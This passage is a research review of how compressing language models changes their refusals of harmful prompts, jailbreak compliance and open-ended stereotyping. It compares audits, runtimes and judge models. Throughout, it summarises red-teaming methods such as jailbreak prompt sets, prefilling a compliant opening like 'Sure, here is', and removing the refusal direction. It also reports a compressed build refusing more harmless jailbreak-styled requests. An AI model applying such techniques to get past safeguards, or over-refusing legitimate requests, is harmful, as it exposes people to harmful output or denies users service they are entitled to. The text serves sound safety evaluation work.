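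The choice of measure matters even more at lower precision. The refusal rate of Llama 3.2 1B in Q2_K fell from 93.6% to 36.8% by keywords but only from 100% to 97.7% by the judge. The build may have kept refusing in unusual words, or it may have produced muddled text that the judge labeled as a refusal. People would have to read the answers to tell which. On the judge's labels, the two GGUF builds in the table lost less than 4 points each and would not have met the 10-point condition.

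Small samples add to the uncertainty. The project estimates that its tests can reliably detect only changes in refusals of about 18 points or more, and four of the nine falls are smaller than that. The other five, in the Llama and Phi-2 models under AWQ and GPTQ, are large by either measure. Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers from across the audit. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. However, both judges are language models and could make the same mistakes.

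### One row, step by step

Llama 3.2 1B refused far fewer harmful prompts after AWQ compression, even though its quality scores on ordinary tasks rose, so those scores alone would be misleading. By keywords, the original refused 206 of the 220 harmful prompts (93.6%) and the AWQ build refused 70 (31.8%), a drop of 61.8 points. Sampling error could shift the second figure by only about 6 points either way. By the judge's labels, the refusal rate fell 37.4 points, from 100% to 62.6%. On ordinary tasks, BERTScore rose by 8.3 points, and a measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference rose by 25.8.

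The quality prompts were ordinary tasks with no harmful requests, so the build's answers to harmful requests can't explain the rise in quality. Banterhearts suggests that they do, because the build writes long, fluent answers where the original wrote short refusals, and quality measures reward length and fluency. It is also hard to see how the errors that rounding adds to the weights could alone bring a model's summaries so much closer to the reference texts.

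### Rounding or the runtime

A likelier explanation is that the comparison changed the runtime, the software that runs the model, as well as the compression. Kadadekar ran the 16-bit original in Ollama, which is based on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in Hugging Face's Transformers library. A runtime wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends, before passing it to the model. The model learned to refuse from messages wrapped in one particular way, so a runtime that wraps them differently may get different behavior from the same weights.

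An earlier experiment from the project shows how large this effect can be. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026) ran compressed builds of Llama 3.2 1B in Ollama and the uncompressed model in vLLM and TGI, two server programs that load Hugging Face files.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Direct harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4-bit and 8-bit builds, in Ollama | 88–95% | 92.5–98.3% |
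| 16-bit model, in vLLM and TGI | 54% | 50% |

The model with no rounding error refused far less often than the compressed builds, so rounding cannot explain its low refusal rate. The team suspects the chat template but has not proved that it is the cause, because the file format and the runtime changed together.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the AWQ row. The 220 harmful prompts consist of 100 direct requests and 120 jailbreaks, so rates of 54% and 50% correspond to 114 refusals. If Transformers treats the uncompressed model as vLLM does, changing the runtime would account for 92 of the 136 lost refusals (from 206 to 114) and compression for the other 44 (from 114 to 70). The true split could be quite different, because Kadadekar gives no refusal rate for the original model in Transformers. Measuring that rate would have taken little extra compute, since the audit already loaded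 the 16-bit models in Transformers to examine their internal signals, and the whole project took about 150 hours of GPU time.

The compression method also affects refusals, separately from the runtime. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen 2.5 1.5B both ran in Transformers, but one refused 59.5% of harmful prompts and the other 36.4%, as measured by keyword matching. By the judge's scoring, the gap was 13 points. Since the runtime was the same, the difference has to come from how the two methods compressed the model. The larger Llama model also seems less sensitive to the runtime. Its overall safety score differed by only about 6 points between Ollama and the server programs, while its AWQ build's refusal rate fell by 23 points. However, the overall score includes bias and truthfulness, so the refusal rate alone may have differed by more than 6 points between runtimes.

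A compressed model may refuse less because its chat template is wrong or because rounding damaged its weights. The effect on users is the same, but developers need to know the cause. Correcting the template takes almost no work and leaves the weights alone, whereas rounding damage requires a new build or a repair.

### Why a quality score is not enough

Kadadekar's main conclusion, that a model can keep its quality without keeping its safety, holds under either explanation. A developer who tested only quality would have approved a product that refuses 70 of 220 harmful prompts in place of one that refuses 206.

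Quality can stand in for safety only if the two rise and fall together in every model. Kadadekar compared them in six models, using 36 pairings of one quality measure with one safety measure. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, quality and refusals fell together almost perfectly, while in Phi-2 they tended to move in opposite directions. These mixed results are less striking than they sound, because if two measures were unrelated, the six models' correlations would all have the same sign only about once in 32 tries. But a quality score that carries no information about refusals is still not a reliable guide to safety.

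Even without compression, a Llama model with its refusals removed matched the normal model on a multiple-choice test. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found a similar gap between refusals and general performance when they compressed only the cache that holds the conversation so far. In Mistral 7B, this removed 15.2% of refusals but raised perplexity by only 3%. They tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights and found no cache precision that was safe for all of them. On a phone, the cache takes up memory that the weights also need, so a developer may well want to compress it. A refusal rate reported for a build is therefore incomplete without the cache setting.

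Designers of compression methods still rely mostly on quality scores. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey of techniques that reshape a model's weights before rounding, found no study of how the choice of technique affects safety.

### Screening by the first words of a refusal

Kadadekar also looked for a quick way to decide which builds need a full safety test. A model that refuses reliably tends to do so in the same few words. The original Llama 3.2 1B most often began refusals with "I can't assist with", while its GPTQ build varied its openings more and its refusals averaged 68 tokens longer.

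The Refusal Template Stability Index turns such changes into a score. It uses four features of a model's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the share whose opening appears only once, how evenly the refusals are spread over different openings, and their average length. The score for a build is

$$\mathrm{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$ from the baseline. Kadadekar rescaled each feature so that the smallest change among the 45 compressed builds counts as 0 and the largest as 1. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that tracked the loss of refusals more closely. In the GPTQ build, the most common opening's share fell by 34 points and the share of one-off openings rose by 41. The build scores 0.43, and anything from 0.40 up counts as high risk.

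Scores below 0.10 count as low risk, and 23 of the 45 builds fall in this group. It includes none of the ten builds whose refusals fell while their quality held or nearly held. Kadadekar got the same outcome after refitting the score's weights 45 times, each time leaving out one build and scoring it with the refitted weights.

The index needs recalibration before anyone uses it on other models. Its weights and 0-to-1 scales come from these 45 builds, so one new build with an extreme change would lower the scores of all the others. Kadadekar also chose the four features and the cutoffs using these builds, and leaving out one build at a time doesn't test those choices. Kadadekar advises refitting the index for models above 13 billion parameters, other judges, other languages and longer conversations.

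The change of runtime may be another reason. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers and scored above the low-risk group. A different chat template could easily change how a refusal begins, so the index may partly reflect the switch of runtime. If so, it might work less well for a developer who runs both versions in the same program.

Kadadekar tried the formula on published answers from two unrelated models, one of which had refused 79 of 100 requests and the other none. The formula returned 0.0, the lowest possible risk, because the second model had no refusals to compare. Kadadekar treats this case as insufficient data, but an automated check without that rule would pass a model that never refuses. The index also saves little work over counting refusals, since a tester has to send the harmful prompts and pick out the refusals for either one.

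### Randomness in the answers

Kadadekar's tests used a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less likely one, so its text varies more. Prasad and Pal (2026) varied temperature and precision together in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. They tested nine models from six families in 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Six language models judged about 322,000 answers.

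In seven of the nine models, attack success was no higher at 4 bits than at 16 bits. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, where it rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. That model was also the least safe before compression, which suggests that compression does the most harm where refusals are already weak.

Temperature mattered more than precision. For vulnerable models at a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of decision instability reached 53%, even where average attack success changed only modestly. A person who gets a refusal can ask again, and on a phone nobody limits the number of attempts. A refusal rate based on one answer per prompt therefore makes such a model look safer than it is. In Chen and colleagues' figures, altered sampling also had the larger effect. It raised attack success for the uncompressed Llama 2 from 0.3% to 29.8%, and AWQ then added less than half as much.

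Prasad and Pal found little sign that compression and high temperature amplify each other's effects. The combined effect was mostly smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Their design does not fully separate the effect of precision from that of quantization method, because every 8-bit build used GPTQ and every 4-bit build used AWQ.

### The audits side by side

The table shows changes in percentage points, with a minus sign where the compressed model became less safe. The audits used different prompts and measures, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

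| Audit | Models | Measure | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 to 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion weights | Safe answers, labeled by a language model | not tested | +0.2 to −8.6 | −4.0 to −14.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, AWQ | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Attack success, altered sampling | −9.3 | −12.6 | not listed |
| Kadadekar, GGUF | 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | Refusals, labeled by a language model | up to 2.6 either way | up to 2.7 either way (Q4_K_M) | up to 16.4 either way |
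| Kadadekar, AWQ and GPTQ | 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | Refusals, labeled by a language model | not tested | changes of up to 56.8 | not tested |
| Prasad and Pal | nine models | Attack success, labeled by six language models | usually little change | seven of nine no worse, one −17.5 | not tested |

Most of the evidence suggests that 8-bit compression is nearly harmless. Kaya compared 8-bit builds of three models with their originals and found that the rate of harmful answers changed by at most 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance. In one of the tests, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but changes in the two directions roughly canceled out. So finding a few requests that the original refuses and the 8-bit build answers does not show that the build is less safe. Chen and colleagues' 9-point rise is the exception, and it may be partly due to their unusual sampling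 settings.

At 2 and 3 bits, damage to refusal is common but uneven. Kaya, Park and colleagues (2026) tried to get around the refusals of GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Kharinaev and colleagues measured losses in both of their 2-bit models, and the linguists confirmed the loss in one. Kadadekar's keyword counts show refusal collapsing in two small models, but the judge's labels mostly do not show this. All the 2-bit builds in these audits were quantized after training, so none of the results applies directly to Apple's model, which adapted to 2 bits during training.

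The audits disagree about 4-bit models, most clearly about those compressed with AWQ. Under AWQ, Llama 3.2 1B's refusals fell by 37 points on the judge's labels in Kadadekar's audit. Llama 3.1 8B lost fewer than 4 points of safe answers in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, and most of Prasad and Pal's models lost nothing. If AWQ itself destroyed refusals, all three audits should have found large losses. Model size may explain part of the difference, but the evidence is mixed. When refusals were counted by keywords, Kadadekar's largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion weights, but the largest change on the judge's labels was presumably in a model with about 7 billion. In Kharinaev and colleagues' tests, Mistral 7B lost more than 8 points under QUIK, while the similar-sized Llama lost nothing. Kaya's experiments point to the particular pattern of rounding errors in each build as a cause.

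Banterhearts advises developers never to use AWQ or GPTQ where safety matters and to choose Q4_K_M or better. The evidence does not support advice this strong. Kadadekar ran the Q4_K_M builds in the same program as their baselines but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in a different one, so the comparison favors Q4_K_M. No one can tell how much of the gap comes from the format until someone runs the original models in Transformers on the same 220 prompts.

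## Experiments on why compression changes refusal

Audits of 4-bit builds could disagree because the underlying models differ or because each build has its own pattern of rounding errors. In the first case, a developer could test once how a model reacts to 4-bit compression and expect the same from every 4-bit build of it. In the second, every build needs its own test.

### Refusal as a margin

The simplest theory treats refusal as a score. A model leans toward refusing or toward complying by some amount $m$, the margin, and refuses when $m$ is positive. Rounding changes the weights slightly, which adds an error to the margin. Suppose these errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. A refusal then turns into compliance when the error is below $-m$, which happens with probability

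$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A refusal with a margin of one $\sigma$ flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two $\sigma$ flips 2% of the time. At a margin of zero the outcome is a coin toss.

Noise of this kind can change the refusal rate even though it is equally likely to push the model toward refusing or answering. If a model refuses 200 prompts by a margin of one $\sigma$ and answers 50 by the same margin, compression turns about 32 refusals into answers and 8 answers into refusals, a net loss of 24 refusals. A model with the opposite imbalance would gain refusals. On this theory, the direction of the change depends on the model, and any disturbance of the same size would produce it.

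Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which score candidate answers so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several replies. The margin is easy to measure here because it is the difference between two answers' scores. They calculated $\sigma$ from the scores before and after compression, without fitting it to the changed decisions. In all 30 combinations of model and 4-bit method, about 89% or more of the changed decisions had margins below two $\sigma$. The formula overpredicted the number of changes in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%, so it gives a cautious estimate for these models.

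Small models may be fragile because more of their decisions are close to a tie. In the same measurements, the share of decisions within two $\sigma$ of a tie fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion in one family of reward models. Phones run models from the lower part of that range.

Near ties also behave as the formula predicts in other kinds of model. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined two models that write several tokens at once. Compression changed 47% of the choices with a margin below 0.1 in one model and 51% in the other.

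The formula did worse on chat models, which are closer to a phone's assistant. When Shewale and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to judge which of two answers was better, the formula predicted that compression would change 23.6% of its verdicts, but compression changed 37.6%. Some of the chat models' verdicts flipped at margins of three to five $\sigma$, where a bell curve predicts almost no flips. Razan and Shivam (2026), whom Kaya cites, similarly found that random noise in the weights predicted too few flips in refusal, although the refusals that broke were the weakest in the original model.

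Compression also doesn't always damage a model that has a thin margin. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studied models that operate software tools, including two versions of Gemma 4 that made mistakes on 19.3% and 19.5% of calls before compression. Compression multiplied the mistakes of one by about 2.5 and those of the other by only 1.05.

### Margins that shrink or shift

In August 2026 Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed that compression shrinks margins rather than just adding noise to them. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, give their formula, which Wu and colleagues fitted to 16 language models:

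$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

where $m'$ is the margin after compression and $c$ is usually below one. If $c$ is 0.5, a refusal held by two $\sigma$ is now held by one, and its chance of flipping rises from 2% to 16%. Shrinkage alone never turns a refusal into an answer, because half of a positive margin is still positive. It leaves the model easier to tip, whether by rounding noise or by a cleverly worded prompt.

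If $m$ measures the lean toward refusal, the offset $b$ shifts every decision in the same direction. With $b = -\sigma/2$ and no shrinkage, a refusal with a margin of one $\sigma$ flips 31% of the time, while an answer with the same margin becomes a refusal only 7% of the time. A small offset can therefore change the refusal rate substantially in a model with many close decisions.

Other experiments only partly support shrinkage. *HiFA4* (2026) found that margins narrowed, even on questions the model still answered correctly, when it computed attention at 4 bits. Attention is the step in which a model relates words to each other. Shewale and colleagues saw margins shrink under round-to-nearest, but adding $c$ and $b$ to their formula improved its predictions in only 17 of 30 settings. Khan and Tiwari compressed a small model that chooses among named options and found almost no shrinkage,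 with $c$ between 0.95 and 1.01. Instead, the model's original choices lost a roughly constant amount of margin, and more at lower precision. None of this work shows what would push refusals in a particular direction.

### Kaya's paired comparison

In November 2026 Kaya tested this directly on three chat models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main builds were made with mlx-lm, a free program for running models on Apple's chips, using round-to-nearest at 4.5 bits per weight. An 8-bit build of each model served as a control.

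In every comparison, the original model and the compressed build answered the same prompts, and a judge model labeled both replies. Kaya then looked at the prompts on which the labels differed. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts held back until Kaya had chosen what to test. The original Llama complied with 54 prompts that the 4-bit build refused, and the build complied with 13 that the original refused. The compliance rate therefore fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a net change of $(13-54)/400$, or −10.3 points. If each of the 67 disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. The 8-bit build's compliance rate differed from the original's by only 1.3 points, which is within chance.

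Kaya also sent Llama's 4-bit build 210 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, and refusals rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed. The build refused more requests that looked like jailbreaks but had not become better at detecting harm, so some users with legitimate requests would get worse service.

The other test measured how easily a model continues a harmful reply that has already begun. Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply into the model's turn and let the model finish. The test is sensitive to weakened refusal, but it isn't a realistic attack on a phone, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals directly. Over 562 harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%.

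The table gives the change in compliance for each 4-bit build, in percentage points. Only Llama's −10.3 and Qwen2.5-3B's +6.2 are statistically significant.

| Model | Jailbreak prompts | Reply already begun |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.8 | −1.6 |

An auditor who ran only the jailbreak test would conclude that 4-bit compression makes models more cautious or has no effect, while one who ran only the other test would conclude that it makes them less cautious. For Llama, the shift on the jailbreak test depended on whether the model generated its own opening words, and it disappeared when Kaya forced the answers to begin with "Sure, here is".

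The results for Qwen3-4B illustrate why Kaya held back 400 prompts during development. The model's 4-bit build complied 10 percentage points more often than the original on the 200 development prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the held-back prompts. The smaller increase was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Changed labels without a changed rate

Kaya calls the share of prompts whose label differs between two versions "churn". In the test with a reply already begun, the 8-bit builds had churn of 3% to 10%, although their overall rates were almost unchanged. Running the same original twice gave identical text, so the program did not cause the differences. But the 8-bit builds reproduced the original's reply word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts. A tiny change in the weights can alter an early token, which affects everything the model writes afterward.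 If the model was close to a tie, the reply can end up with either label.

Churn at 4 bits was 8% to 19%, which is comparable to the variation from ordinary randomness. When Kaya sampled replies from the same original model twice, the labels differed on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama. So at 4 bits too, individual changed answers are weak evidence of damage.

Churn also limits how small a shift a test can detect. The standard error of a paired shift is roughly $\sqrt{\text{churn}/n}$ for $n$ prompts. With 17% churn and 400 prompts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 points either way. Halving that interval takes about 1,600 prompts, several times as many as most of the audits used.

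*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured how often decisions changed in two models that choose from fixed options instead of writing replies. Restarting llama.cpp changed no decisions, while 8-bit compression in the same program changed about 1%. Moving the uncompressed models to a different runtime generally changed fewer decisions than 8-bit compression did. Kaya sent identical tokens to two runtimes and found that the uncompressed models' rates differed by 2.5 points for one model and 0.8 for another, differences that could be due to chance. Changing the runtime therefore seems to matter little when the input is identical, so the large gap between runtimes in the audits is more likely to come from the chat template than from differences in arithmetic.

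### Imitation rounding errors

To find out whether the model or the build determines the direction of the shift, Kaya made copies of Llama and Qwen2.5-3B that stored their weights at 16 bits, with a chosen error added to imitate rounding. Kaya first added the real 4-bit error to check that the copies behaved like compressed models. They did, with shifts of −10.7 points for Llama and +4.8 for Qwen2.5-3B.

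The other copies changed the pattern, sign or size of that error. Take a weight of 0.12 that rounds to 0.10, an error of −0.02:

- The mirrored copy reverses the error, so the weight becomes 0.14.
- A shuffled copy gives the weight an error that belonged to another weight in its group, so the group keeps the same set of errors in a different order.
- A Gaussian copy replaces the errors with random numbers from a bell curve, scaled so that each row of weights changes by the same total amount as before.
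- The half-dose copy uses 0.11 and the double-dose copy 0.08.

Kaya ran each model on the test where its 4-bit build had behaved differently. The table shows the change in compliance from the original model, in points.

| Version | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real 4-bit build | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Three shuffled copies | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
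| Three Gaussian copies | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Mirrored copy | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Half dose | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Double dose | −17.8 | +10.7 |

The specific pattern of rounding errors set most of the direction in which behavior changed. The real builds moved Llama toward refusal and Qwen2.5-3B toward compliance. If the model determined the direction, the shuffled, Gaussian and mirrored copies should all have done the same. The six random copies instead averaged −1.1 points for Llama and +0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B, both indistinguishable from zero, and the mirrored copies moved the opposite way from the real builds. Behavior also changed almost in proportion to the real error as it was scaled from −1 times its size (the mirrored copy) to twice its size.

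In the margin formula, each pattern seems to have its own offset $b$. Every prompt passes through the same altered weights, so the errors on different prompts can go in the same direction instead of canceling. The offset averages near zero over many random patterns, but a developer who compresses a model gets only one such pattern, and a single pattern can have a large offset, as the Gaussian copy (+6.5) and the shuffled copy (−7.3) show.

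The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled copies all moved toward refusal and averaged nearly half the real shift, so part of its change may come from errors of roughly that kind, regardless of their order. Averaging the real and mirrored results, which cancels any effect that reverses with the sign, leaves −3.3 points, about a third of the shift. Neither mirrored result is significant on its own, but each differs clearly from the real build. Six random copies give only a rough idea of what other patterns would do.

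### Why formats and likelihood are poor guides

Different compression methods leave very different errors in the same model. In Kaya's builds, GPTQ's errors had a correlation-like similarity of about 0.3 to those of round-to-nearest, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one. For AWQ, the similarity was 0.13 or below. The methods also affected refusal differently. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift, at +4.8 points, but not Llama's. GPTQ shifted Llama by −5.2 points and damaged Qwen2.5-3B so badly that Kaya excluded that build. Q4_K_M from llama.cpp did not significantly shift either model.

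These results explain how careful audits of 4-bit builds can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. They also fit Kadadekar's finding that Q4_K_M builds changed little, but Kaya did not measure anything that could predict which formats are safe. The extra half bit per weight does not explain Q4_K_M's result on Qwen2.5-3B, because another build with 5.0 bits per weight did change that model's behavior.

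In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly every compression method did the most damage on the same passages of web text. Across 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods, the damage had an average correlation of 0.82. They measured the size of the damage, not its direction, so the model could determine which prompts are vulnerable to compression while the build determines how the responses to them change. Consistent with this, Shewale and colleagues found that one 4-bit format, NF4, made one family of reward models easier to fool with persuasive wrong answers and another family harder to fool.

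Developers often check a build by its perplexity on a reference text, which is lower when the build gives the text a higher probability. Kaya used the original model's replies to 200 harmless prompts as the reference. The half-dose copy of Llama had only about 0.5% higher perplexity on these replies, a difference few developers would notice, yet it complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 percentage points less often. The check can also raise a false alarm. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% but left its rate of harmful replies almost unchanged.

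Likelihood averages over every token in ordinary replies, whereas a refusal can depend on the first few tokens of an unusual one. Khan and Tiwari cite research on 802 compressed copies of 19 language models, in which the amount of probability that compression shifted was closely correlated with the number of token choices that changed. Such a measure can predict how many choices will change, but not in which direction.

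### How far Kaya's results reach

Kaya tested three small models from two companies, with one reply per prompt and no random sampling. Only the test with a reply already begun has human labels, all by Kaya, who didn't know which build had written each reply. Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points by those labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, compared with 6.2 by the judge model's. Much of the gap comes from replies that were cut off at 128 tokens just as they were starting to comply, which Kaya tended to count as harmful and the judge tended to pass. Both sets of labels show a shift in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. For Llama's jailbreak result, a second judge model, Llama Guard 3, also found a drop, of 7.2 points.

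The experiment didn't include any makers' builds produced with quantization-aware training, so its results can't be used to predict whether or how refusals changed in Apple's 2-bit model. This training adjusts the weights as well as rounding them, which could remove an offset or create one. Apple could use Kaya's paired design to test for this.

### The refusal direction stays while behavior moves

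Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones gives a direction in the space of activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing this one direction from the activations stops a model from refusing, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

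Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B after compression. In the 8-bit and AWQ quantized versions, they found it at the same layer and token position as in the originals, and erasing or adding it still controlled refusal. They reported a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the directions before and after quantization, where 1 means identical. Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, often changed where the direction was found.

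That number needs a comparison, because researchers estimate the direction from a sample of prompts and two samples never agree perfectly. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the similarity to expect between two independent estimates from a single model:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts of each kind, $d$ is the length of the list of activations, and $\rho$ is how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie relative to their spread. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 89 prompts of each kind, the formula gives a similarity of 0.982. Varshney measured a similarity of 0.9999 between the directions in the original and an 8-bit version, so no movement was detectable. At 4 bits the similarity was 0.965, lower than sampling error could explain, so the direction had turned slightly, by about 15 degrees.

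Refusal behavior can change a lot even when the refusal direction stays nearly intact, because refusal also depends on how far the activations lie along that direction. Varshney built an artificial example in which every score moved by the same amount. The ranking of harmful and harmless cases did not change, but accuracy at the old cutoff fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. A uniform shift in a model's refusal margin could have the same effect.

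Kaya measured this position along the direction and found it an informative but unreliable guide to behavior. The real 4-bit error moved Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama slightly toward it, matching their behavior, and the mirrored errors moved each model the opposite way. But a Gaussian copy of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far from refusal as the real build without becoming significantly more compliant. The real build moved even further on the jailbreak prompts, where its behavior didn't shift. Measuring a model's activations therefore can't yet replace sending it the prompts and labeling the replies.

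### Compressing the conversation cache

The KV cache stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each token in the conversation so far. Xu and colleagues compressed this cache while leaving the weights at 16 bits, which sometimes had far larger effects than any Kaya saw from 4-bit weights. Qwen2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache, and 68.8% when only the first layer's cache was compressed to 3 bits. Gemma 2 9B lost almost none at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Perplexity was an unreliable indicator of lost refusals. It did not reveal Mistral 7B's losses, and for Llama 3.1 it rose to 31 at 3 bits even though the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

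Xu and colleagues trace the losses to shared scaling factors. A few channels, or positions in the keys and values, hold much larger numbers than the rest. When all the channels share one scaling factor, the numbers in the small channels are rounded to only a few distinct values. In some models, the signals behind refusal appear to lie in these small channels. Giving each channel its own factor prevented 77% of the lost refusals at Mistral 7B's most sensitive layer. It helped less in models such as Qwen2.5-7B, where those signals overlap with the large channels. Xu and colleagues estimate that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more exposed to rounding error than the model's activity as a whole, though the estimate assumes that refusal accounts for very little of that activity.

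At 2 bits, models can stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones altogether. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had originally refused. This resembles a $c$ close to zero in the margin formula, where the model keeps little of its original lean toward refusing or answering.

Their measure counts refusals that turn into answers without subtracting answers that turn into refusals, so it includes churn. Churn could explain most of a loss of a few percent, but not a loss of 90%. Counting refusals by keyword would add another error, since *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes softer refusals under cache compression that keyword searches miss. Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by using a trained classifier, whose labels agreed well with human reviewers' labels.

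The number of bits alone doesn't determine how many refusals a compressed cache removes either. In vLLM, one 8-bit cache format removed 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals and another removed 7.1%, while a simulated 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values removed 0.2%. Longer conversations may add to the risk. When Xu and colleagues used role-play or trust-building over several turns, Qwen2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache and Mistral 7B lost none. A phone that compresses both weights and cache would combine the two errors, but neither Kaya nor Xu and colleagues measured that combination.

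## Tests of bias, languages and factual knowledge after compression

A refusal test records only whether a model declines a harmful request. Researchers have also tested whether models stereotype groups when asked for ordinary advice, become less safe in Korean, or give the wrong meaning of a word. These tests have some of the same problems as the refusal audits, namely missing baselines and scores that depend heavily on the judge.

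### Stereotypes that nobody asked for

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether compressed models introduce stereotypes when answering open-ended questions. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, tested at 5.2, 2.8 and 1.1 bits per weight. The study also tested Gemma-4-31B at 4.9 and 2.2 bits per weight and screened five smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B are both larger than any model that now runs on a phone.

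The test has 320 requests in eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. They cover 13 social categories, such as religion, age and disability. In an example from Ferrara (2026), *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, a landlord needs advice about rent because some tenants, both college students and middle-aged people, are two months behind. An answer that generalizes about students contains a stereotype the request didn't call for. A second language model judges each answer, using a stereotyped claim supplied with the request as a guide.

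In the July 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 5, used as the judge, found stereotypes in 23.8% of the Qwen answers at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits. The same builds refused about 98% of direct harmful requests and chose the unbiased option on about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Ferrara concluded that a compressed model can pass the standard checks and still reach users "markedly more biased".

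The July figures don't justify the word "more" because they include no result for the original model on the open-ended test. A revised version, with judge labels from November, adds that result. The uncompressed Qwen model endorsed stereotypes in 29.5% of its answers and the 1-bit model in 31.3%, so nearly all of the bias was present before compression.

The result still matters for the choice of test, because a developer who checked only refusals and multiple-choice answers would miss stereotypes in more than a quarter of open-ended answers, whether or not the model was compressed. Ferrara's explanation is that training directly rewards refusing and picking the unbiased option, but seldom rewards leaving a stereotype out of ordinary advice, so the model does that by a narrower margin. By the margin formula, rounding should then do more damage to open-ended answers. The theory is reasonable,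 but there is little to explain, since the rise was less than 2 points.

### How much depends on the judge

Ferrara first scored the answers with Qwen3-8B, a small model from the same family as the one under test. In its labels, the stereotype rate nearly doubled with compression, from 4.2% to 7.8%. When Claude scored the answers, the rates were three to six times as high and barely changed with compression. On a shared sample of 160 answers, Claude agreed with a second outside judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's labels were uncorrelated with either judge's. The rise in Qwen3-8B's labels is therefore weak evidence that compression adds bias.

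Some flagged answers were also fairly mild. An outside judge rated the severity of 48 answers that the small judge had flagged as stereotyped. It found no biased content in 10 and a stated generalization about a group in 33, and it rated none as the most severe kind.

Even an outside judge's scoring can change without warning. For the revision, Ferrara had a newer Gemini model relabel 150 answers a day after it first scored them, and it dropped 24 of its 75 findings of stereotyping. The likely cause was an automatic update to the program that sent the answers, which had started adding about 520 tokens of its own before Ferrara's instructions. Claude dropped none of its findings. Anyone who scores the original model one week and the compressed build the next could mistake such a change for an effect of compression.

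### When heavy compression does change the answers

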